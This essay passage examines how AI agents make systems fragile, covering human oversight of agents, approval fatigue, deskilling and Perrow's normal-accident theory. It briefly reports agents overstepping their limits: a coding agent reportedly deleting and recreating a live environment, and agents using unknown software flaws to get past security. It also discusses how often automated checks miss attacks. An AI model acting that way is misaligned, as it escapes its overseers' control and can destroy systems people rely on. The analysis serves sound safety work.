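4. **Ask whether the harm spreads.** In their paper on precaution, Taleb and colleagues argue that people can judge this from a system's connections without calculating any probabilities. An engineer can trace which systems accept an agent's output even if nobody knows how often the output will be wrong.
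5. **Ask whether anyone can reverse the harm, and how long that would take.** The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats both cascading and hard-to-reverse harm as signs of a systemic risk, according to Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.
6. **Rank.** Put practices that could cause a large and permanent loss first, then those whose harm spreads, and order the rest by how much H falls without the practice.

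The online shop might end up with the following list. All the figures are invented, and H would be zero without each practice.

| Practice | Outage on a quiet, usual and busy day (hours) | H | Does harm spread to others? | Can the shop reverse it? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can edit the customer database and its only backup | 0, 1, 3 | 0.5 | No | No | 1 |
| Agents update a payment program that other shops also use | 1, 3, 8 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes, within a day | 2 |
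| Agents release changes to all servers at once | 1, 2, 9 | 3 | No | Yes, within hours | 3 |

Ranking by H alone would give the opposite order. Hours of outage are a poor measure of how much the shop would lose if its only customer records were gone. Whether a loss can be undone must therefore override H, but only when the loss is large. Deleting an old mailing list is also permanent, but it does little harm.

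The order also depends on who is ranking. Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary rule only to ruin that spreads, and they treat a gamble with one's own farm as largely a personal matter. A regulator might therefore start with the payment program, while the shop's owner would start with the database.

### How the test fails

The calculation needs a figure for the harm at the high level of stress, and often nobody has one. If the busy-day outage lasts h hours, the shop's H is (h − 3)/2. Engineers who have never seen a day with 150 changes might guess anything from 3 to 15 hours, which puts H between 0 and 6. They could narrow the range by running such a day on a copy of the system. But they would still miss any danger nobody thought to include, a limit Taleb and Douady acknowledge.

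Researchers have begun to stress-test AI agents, but their results can be hard to use for this purpose. De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, tested a single AI agent and four arrangements of several agents on 50 clean banking-risk questions and 500 versions with contradictions, vague references, stale figures or too much detail. Answer quality fell by about a third under stress in all five designs, but two averages, one for clean questions and one for stressed ones, can't show whether harm accelerates. They also calculated a "gap" that was positive for every design, but a positive gap is not the same as a positive H, because the gap measures how widely the stress appears to spread, not how much harm it does.

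Even good data can mislead if harm jumps just outside the tested range. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of ready-made answers that handles 90% of requests, so the site can serve 3,000 a second. Tests at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 would show no outages, so H would be 0. At 3,300, the database receives 330 requests a second and starts to fail. If the cache breaks while the site is serving 3,000, the database receives all of them, ten times what it can handle.

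Users' software then resends the failed requests, which adds to the load, so the overload can continue after the original fault is gone. Huang and colleagues studied 22 failures that sustained themselves in similar ways. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to this kind of failure.

Networks that depend on each other can also collapse suddenly. In the mathematical model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul, 2009), a single random network holds together until its points average one link each, but two that depend on each other both collapse once the average falls below 2.445. According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a single network breaks down gradually, while a little extra damage near the threshold can bring down a dependent pair. Three tests on the safe side of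 that threshold might give no warning of a collapse.

The best response is to repeat the test with larger steps, though a system that has passed at every level so far can still break at the next one. In the IMF paper, Taleb and colleagues concede that there is no obvious point at which to stop, and they say testers should never pretend to know the whole curve.

Testing beyond the breaking point causes the opposite mistake. If the shop is down all day at both 100 and 150 changes, its outages are 1, 24 and 24 hours and H is −11.5, which would wrongly imply that the shop benefits from more stress. H also doesn't detect harm that is high but rises steadily. Outages of 10, 20 and 30 hours over three different weeks give an H of 0, the same as outages of 1, 2 and 3 hours, although they are much worse. People should therefore look at the harm figures before they calculate H.

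Practices that reduce everyday harm but increase extreme harm are the hardest to judge. The cache is one such practice. It makes the site faster and cheaper on every ordinary day, so each uneventful month looks like evidence for keeping it, and tests at ordinary levels give the same impression. The agents that de la Chica and colleagues tested show this pattern faintly. Of the five designs, a group of three analysts whose answers a fourth agent combined scored highest on clean questions (0.840, against 0.831 for the single agent) but lowest on stressed ones (0.543, against 0.566). The differences are small and may be noise, but a bank that compared the designs only on clean questions would have chosen the one that did worst under stress.

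Taleb and Douady note that one system can be more fragile than another at a mild threshold and less fragile at a severe one. Before looking at any results, the shop should therefore decide what size of loss it most wants to avoid, then test as close to that loss as it safely can.

### Ordinary failures and unrecoverable loss

A practice can be fragilizing without threatening ruin, as Taleb and West recognise when they distinguish local fragility from fragility in the extremes. Staged release cuts the shop's busy-day outage from 9 hours to 3, but the shop would survive either outage. If the shop's real danger is an agent that erases the customer database and its backup, staged release may not reduce that danger. Anyone concerned with catastrophic risk therefore has to ask whether removing a practice makes an unrecoverable loss less likely or only reduces the number of ordinary failures.

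A drop in ordinary failures is weak evidence that catastrophe has become less likely. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, researchers at Amazon report that existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. But a rare kind of failure sustains itself after its cause is gone, and the worst cases spread to other services and affect millions of people. A cloud company could keep reducing its ordinary failures without making these rare ones any less likely.

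A better approach is to trace how the catastrophe would happen and check whether the practice is part of that path. Chin does this for six catastrophic AI risks, following each from the hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model that can help make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass death. Chin classes this path as linear, meaning it runs directly from misuse to harm and doesn't depend on small failures combining. We therefore couldn't learn anything about this path from an H calculated from a company's outages.

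If every path to the catastrophe requires the practice, removing it prevents the catastrophe. If the practice only makes one of the steps easier, removing it makes the catastrophe less likely, and even a small reduction can be worthwhile because yearly chances of ruin add up. If none of the steps depends on the practice, the company may still want to remove it to reduce outages, but shouldn't count that as protection against catastrophe.

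## Taking people out of decisions

Taking people out of a decision makes a system more fragile if they would have caught rare, serious errors that nothing else catches. If they were approving almost everything without looking, removing them may do little harm, and a good automated check can do better than they did. Like the database cache, removing people usually helps under ordinary conditions but does harm when something unusual happens.

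### How people leave a decision

Suppose a hosting company uses AI agents to look after its customers' websites. At first, an engineer approves every action before an agent takes it. After a few weeks without problems, the company asks engineers to approve only exceptional actions, such as deleting a database. Later, the agents act freely while an engineer watches a log and interrupts if something looks wrong. Eventually the engineer moves on to other work, and the company learns of mistakes when customers report them.

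The company loses a different safeguard at each step. When engineers approve only exceptions, they don't review a dangerous action that the software has classed as routine. When they only watch, they can still stop an agent that is slowly filling a disk, but not a deletion that takes half a second. Once nobody is watching, the company depends on backups and customer complaints.

Some of the best data on this drift comes from a February 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, users then had to approve each action by hand. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.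 Anthropic calls this a steady accumulation of trust. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the longest stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners, about 9% against 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they tended to do so when something seemed unusual. These users were still involved, but had moved from approving to watching. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the engineer Osmani places most software work at a similar point, where people hand over a bounded task, stay close enough to interrupt and rely on evidence such as passing tests.

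Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, since August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans send each action to an automated check, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. New users therefore start out approving only the exceptions that software selects.

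### Why a person in the loop may miss errors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the operator with what they couldn't automate, mostly rare emergencies. But operators kept up their skill and knew what the plant was doing by handling the routine parts, so the better the automation works, the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". At the hosting company, an engineer who has spent two years approving changes without making any may have to rebuild a broken database by hand.

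People also stop reading what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more requests, so doubling the number of requests slightly more than doubles the number of dangerous commands that get through. By the test in the previous section, the arrangement is only mildly fragile, because testers missed most of the commands from the start.

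Automation bias affects even people who are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This is good evidence that experts can be misled, but poor evidence of how often it happens, because the AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake.

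An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI system that failed to flag them. Training may not prevent such errors. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced this effect.

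Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert. This weakens the case for treating automation bias as a special danger of machines. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may anchor on it too.

An agent's work is harder to review than a single suggestion, because one task can produce pages of plans, commands and intermediate results. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code that passes its tests is correct. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training an agent on their approvals rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim.

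Critics reply that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which may be an example.

### Whether people lose their skills

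The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They counted only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

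A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients. But Sánchez points out that the study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect might explain the fall. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily produce. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5%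 while they had AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the analysis allowed for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian team didn't count growths under 5 millimetres, and in an earlier trial the AI helped most with small adenomas, so doctors could have become somewhat worse at finding the smallest growths without changing the Norwegian results. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors used it on some days and not others, and may have relaxed on the days without it. The evidence so far makes deskilling plausible and worth measuring, but a company shouldn't assume that its staff have either lost or kept their skills.

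### Removing a check that almost never refuses

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed.

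A check's value depends on how many dangerous actions it stops that nothing else would have stopped, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that it is useless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses 0.1% of actions, while a reviewer who refuses 3% at random stops only about 3% of the dangerous ones.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 143. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943. At these rates, if the hosting company's agents attempted ten dangerous actions a day, reviewers like these would stop one or two. The automated check would stop about nine, with or without the reviewers.

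These figures warrant caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. The commands were also plainly dangerous. Software may do worse with a command that looks harmless but breaks a customer promise that only the engineer knows about. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

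The automated check missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research tried on it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An attacker who finds a command that the check misses can use it against every customer, whereas human reviewers vary in what they catch. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Removing approval of every command therefore loses little if a tested automated check replaces it. If nothing replaces it, the one or two dangerous actions a day that the hosting company's reviewers stopped will go through, and any one of them could destroy a customer's only database. The higher refusal rate for plans suggests that the reviewers would be more useful checking plans. Some of those refusals must be matters of taste, but they show that people still exercise judgement when asked about something they can understand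 and care about.

### When fewer human checks work better

The strongest evidence for reducing human review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

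Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group, against 73.8% with two radiologists, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Sánchez reports detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. Women in the AI-supported group also had slightly fewer cancers that appeared between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, though that difference may be due to chance.

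This result counts against the claim that taking people out of a decision always makes it worse. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, and two read the scans that seemed to need it. The researchers removed the second reader from cases where that reader was least likely to find anything, which is much more careful than letting users click "don't ask again".

The trial also covered only one screening programme and one AI system, over about 20 months. If a later update made that system miss one type of tumour, it would miss those tumours in every clinic at once, and the remaining radiologists might miss them too, as the readers in the British study did. Two radiologists working separately are less likely to both start missing the same type. The trial can't show how the AI arrangement would perform with such a fault, because none seems to have occurred.

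A person who overrules a more accurate machine can make the result worse. In a test on six written cases, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. In a trial of 900 people, an AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease without any specialist met its targets, with 87.2% sensitivity.

Keeping a person in every decision can also hide a bad system. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers finally checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors had been involved throughout, but each saw one patient at a time, which isn't enough to judge an error rate. Somebody has to measure results across all the decisions, whether or not people approve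 each one.

### The disputed cases at Amazon and in Minab

In December 2025 an Amazon Web Services tool that shows customers their cloud spending went down in one region. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* summarises a *Financial Times* report on the outage. Four sources told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a problem without intervention, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment. The sources also blamed the agent for a second outage.

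Amazon replied that the cause was user error, that the outage was very limited and that the claim of a second outage was "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*). Amazon argues that the same mistake could have happened with any tool or by hand.

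The two accounts disagree mainly about who was to blame. In both, a person or an agent could delete a live system without a second person's agreement. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which puts a person back in the decision. Amazon is right that the danger lay in the permission, and narrowing it would have reduced the risk from careless engineers as well as from agents.

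In a later case at Amazon, an error got through even though a person was in the loop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on the company's shopping site in one week in March 2026. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denies adding new approval rules, although one of its executives promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the site in an internal note. More friction would not have helped the engineer, who could not have known that the wiki was outdated.

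The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was far graver, killing about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. The role of AI in the strike remains in dispute. Early in the war, the American military used Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said a human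 makes the final decision.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Several teams may have worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But Amodei's assurance means little unless we know how much time the reviewer had, what they could see and whether they could refuse. If the intelligence was out of date, another hour with the same file might not have helped, because the reviewer would have needed a recent photograph.

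### AI research and gradual disempowerment

An outage at Amazon is far from catastrophic. Taking people out of decisions comes closest to catastrophic risk when AI companies let their models build better models. Without people in that process, a fault in one model can pass into the next, and the company may be using the faulty model to check the new one.

The process is already speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from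 AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

These figures measure how fast the research moves and don't show that people have lost control of it. But faster research weakens human review unless the review gets faster too. If the pace of progress doubles, models change as much during a six-week safety review as they used to in twelve weeks. AI could help reviewers keep up, but they would then depend on the systems they are reviewing.

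METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

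The previous section suggested tracing a path to catastrophe and asking whether a practice is part of it. Taking away people's power to halt the next model's training or refuse its release is part of such a path. Having no one approve each line of an agent's code probably isn't, because a dangerous model could come from code that looks fine line by line. An AI company that wants to save its staff's attention should give up line-by-line approvals long before it gives up human decisions about training and release.

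Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for one role after another, those institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Each replacement can be sensible by itself, as the Swedish screening trial shows, but together they could still cause an existential catastrophe.

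This argument is hard to test because, if it is right, the local evidence will look good until late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crisis, a war or a public backlash could interrupt it and give people a chance to take decisions back. They could do so only if somebody still had the knowledge and authority to do the work, so the objection is also a reason to preserve both.

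Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, because one company can't prevent this outcome by keeping its own reviewers. But their argument also implies that before an organisation hands over a decision to AI, it should ask whether people such as voters or employees influence the organisation mainly because a human has to make that decision. Accident records can't answer that question.

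### Which decisions to keep

Suppose the hosting company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. If engineers spend 30 seconds reviewing each one, the review takes about 83 hours a day, more than ten people could do in eight hours without a break. They will almost certainly start approving actions without reading them. Now suppose 200 of those actions are irreversible, such as deleting data, paying an invoice or emailing every customer. If engineers review only these, they can spend five minutes on each instead of 30 seconds, and the total is under 17 hours a day, or about two people's work.

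The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly, and the company shouldn't let the agent decide which of its own actions are irreversible. The company can instead require a person's approval for any command able to delete, pay or publish. Engineers should also check a random sample of the other actions, because many small reversible changes can add up to a large one. Checking 100 a day at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. If 1% of the routine actions are faulty, a careful engineer has a 63% chance of finding at least one each day and a more than 99% chance over a five-day week.

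The company can often shrink the list of irreversible actions. Keeping deleted files for 30 days before erasing them makes most deletions reversible. If that removes 150 of the 200 actions from the list, the remaining 50 take about four hours a day.

A few other decisions belong on the list even if they are rare. People should decide whether an agent gets new permissions and whether anyone may change or switch off the checks on it, because a mistake there affects every later action. At an AI company, people should also decide whether to train and release a more capable model. Engineers can leave routine, reversible and easily tested choices to software, especially where measurements show that it chooses better.

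### What a real check requires

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but can't exercise independent judgement. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and an organisation could appear to comply by employing such a reviewer. A working check has several requirements:

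- **Time.** The company should set a minimum for each kind of decision and limit how many a reviewer handles in a shift. Five minutes for a deletion means nothing if the queue holds 300 of them.
- **Information.** The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the customer's original request or the date of the wiki page. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, so that its answer can't anchor them.
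- **Authority.** A reviewer must be able to refuse without asking permission or missing a productivity target. It helps if the reviewer doesn't benefit from the action going ahead.
- **Practice.** Engineers who may have to restore a database by hand should do it regularly, without the agent. This also shows the company whether they still can.

These requirements cost money, so the list of decisions has to be short. They may also annoy people. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI.

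### How to tell that a check has become nominal

The most direct way to find out whether a check is nominal is to plant known errors, as Anthropic did, with a safeguard so that approving one has no effect. Counting approvals isn't enough because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may have an excellent system to review or may have stopped reviewing. If the hosting company plants 20 errors in a month and the engineers catch 18, the check is probably working, because engineers who catch only 70% of errors would catch at least 18 about one month in 28. If they catch 3, their catch rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers.

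Other signs are easier to collect but also easier to misread. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the action is more complicated. Reviewers who never ask for more information when the stakes rise have probably stopped checking. The company can also ask when a reviewer last changed an outcome. All this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and if managers use it to rate staff, reviewers will learn to delay their approvals by a few minutes to make their reviews look longer.

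When a check turns out to exist in name only, the company should first give its reviewers fewer cases and better information, then plant errors again. If the reviewers still miss most of the errors, the company should remove every permission it would not give an unsupervised agent.

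## Connecting AI to systems where failures spread fast

Connecting AI to a system makes that system more fragile if a fault can then spread faster than people can stop it. Restricting the AI's permissions only partly solves this, because a small permitted action can set off failures in equipment the AI never touches. The danger depends as much on the system as on the AI. *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of why failures spread in some systems.

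### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow begins by imagining the morning of a job interview. Your coffee pot cracks, so you run late, rush out and lock your keys inside. You had hidden a spare key, but you lent it to a friend. Your neighbour's car won't start, and the buses aren't running, so other people have taken all the taxis. Each failure is trivial and has a backup. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow attributes the disaster to the structure of the system rather than to any individual failure.

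Perrow saw the same pattern at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. A gauge seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

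Two properties make such accidents possible. The first is what Perrow calls interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another "outside the normal production sequence" (quoted in *when accidents are normal*). The bus stoppage affected the taxis in this way. The second is tight coupling, which leaves no time or room to stop a failure before it reaches the next part.

People can usually manage a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled. A university is complex, but if a timetable error puts two classes in one room, one of them can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand the few ways it can fail. When a system is both, operators don't have the time they need to work out what is happening. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic management books, adds that their corrections can make things worse because they can't read the system's state,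 as happened at Three Mile Island.

Perrow argued that reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem, because no organisation can fully meet the needs of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for strict central procedures, since there is no time to debate, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. Adding backups may not help either, because each backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear power but only restrict or improve most other risky technologies.

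### The dispute over Perrow

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too gloomy. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, all of which did dangerous work every day with few accidents. Their high-reliability theory attributes this record to constant training, people checking one another's work, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. For example, even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

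Sagan, who warned about adding guards to nuclear sites, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses and sided mostly with Perrow, even though the fact that no weapon had detonated accidentally looked like good evidence for the optimists.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents*, the engineer Nancy Leveson and two colleagues reject both theories. They call Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic and doubt that the high-reliability findings apply widely. The second doubt matters for AI because carrier crews repeat the same operations with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a company's AI agent may behave differently after next month's update.

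The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made a more basic complaint in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), that Perrow placed industries on a chart of complexity and coupling by judgement and offered no way to measure either. After any accident, somebody can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled, so the theory is hard to prove wrong. Hopkins also argued that the Three Mile Island accident was foreseeable, because the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier and operators there had made a similar mistake.

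In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend this point to disasters in general, arguing that people usually knew about the risks beforehand and failed to act for organisational, political or economic reasons. But they agree with Perrow that a system can fail while every part works as specified, so a model's high score on a safety benchmark doesn't make the system around it safe. They also prefer designing a hazard out of a system to controlling it, which is close to via negativa.

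An organisation can measure coupling well enough to act, though Hopkins is right that there is no agreed scale for it. It can compare the time a fault takes to reach the next system with the time people need to notice it and cut the link. Suppose water dosed with too much of a chemical takes three hours to travel from a pumping station to the nearest tap. If staff test the water every hour and need 30 minutes to close a valve, they have at least 90 minutes to spare. If they test every four hours, they may be up to 90 minutes late. Complexity is harder to measure because faults can spread along paths that nobody has thought of and so nobody has timed.

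### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In November 2026, work at one radio site in rural Arkansas halted flight departures across the United States for more than four hours. The contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fibre on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians failed to install a new router in El Dorado on 21 October. A technician tried again on 13 November and had more trouble. According to AFP's *FAA reveals cause of outage that cancelled 16,000 flights*, he didn't know the fibre line had a fault and "ultimately forced through" the router.

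This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The FAA put the volume at roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). That rate, only 200 to 250 a second, overwhelmed the ageing equipment. Radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both the main and the backup lines. The network settled after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another new router had also malfunctioned.

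People suspected AI early on. Three days before, the FAA had extended SMART, an AI system that predicts congestion, to the airspace of all 22 centres. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that officials and its developer denied any link, and that SMART only makes recommendations for people to consider. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin still told Fox News he believed "super intelligence" was behind a week of failures that also hit Microsoft and several banks.

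The investigation found another cause. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a bad installation had combined with the flawed line. L3Harris puts more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither explanation involves AI, so the case is not evidence that AI causes outages, but it does show how tight coupling spreads a fault from any source. If an AI agent had forced the same router into service, the same flood would have followed.

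Both Perrow and his critics could cite this case as support. Bedford said he was surprised that a router in such a remote place could have this effect, and *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reports that the same routers had behaved differently in 68 earlier projects. But there were also warnings, including the failed attempt in October and a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights after a technician misconfigured a router. The 68 good installations were also weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. If each had independently carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a one in sixteen chance of completing all 68 without one.

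The emergency response consisted largely of removals. L3Harris blocked two sites, and the FAA switched off one function on more than 60 other routers and stopped installing new ones. People could take these steps without knowing exactly why the first router had failed, but they needed to know where the flood was coming from. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed inadequate monitoring as well as the router. A removal in an emergency may therefore depend on a monitoring tool added earlier.

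Perrow wrote that better organisation and technology had reduced coupling in air traffic control, and the ground stop partly supports this. The FAA could halt departures as a precaution because aircraft on the ground can wait, but the communications network had no equivalent way to pause.

### What AI adds to a tightly coupled system

AI can shorten the time people have to notice a fault. When technicians install one router a week, each installation is a small test, and if the third router misbehaves, they have two others to check. An agent that configures 60 routers in an evening may finish before the first one fails, leaving people with 60 to check.

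Agents can also take actions that nobody listed in advance, whereas an engineer can list everything a simple pump controller can do because a programmer specified each action. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses an incident at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which agents pursuing a task used previously unknown software flaws to get past security. He writes that a colleague who did this would seem unreasonable, and people are used to predicting how colleagues will behave.

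The same flexibility makes agents useful. Hochstein cites Ashby's law, which says that a controller's responses must be as varied as the situations it has to handle. He expects some companies to let agents respond first to outages, and expects the agents to fix many of them. But he predicts that an agent will eventually meet a problem it can't solve and make it worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineer would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, and may have to work against an agent that is still making them. Human operators made a similar mistake at Three Mile Island, and an agent could make many more changes in the same time.

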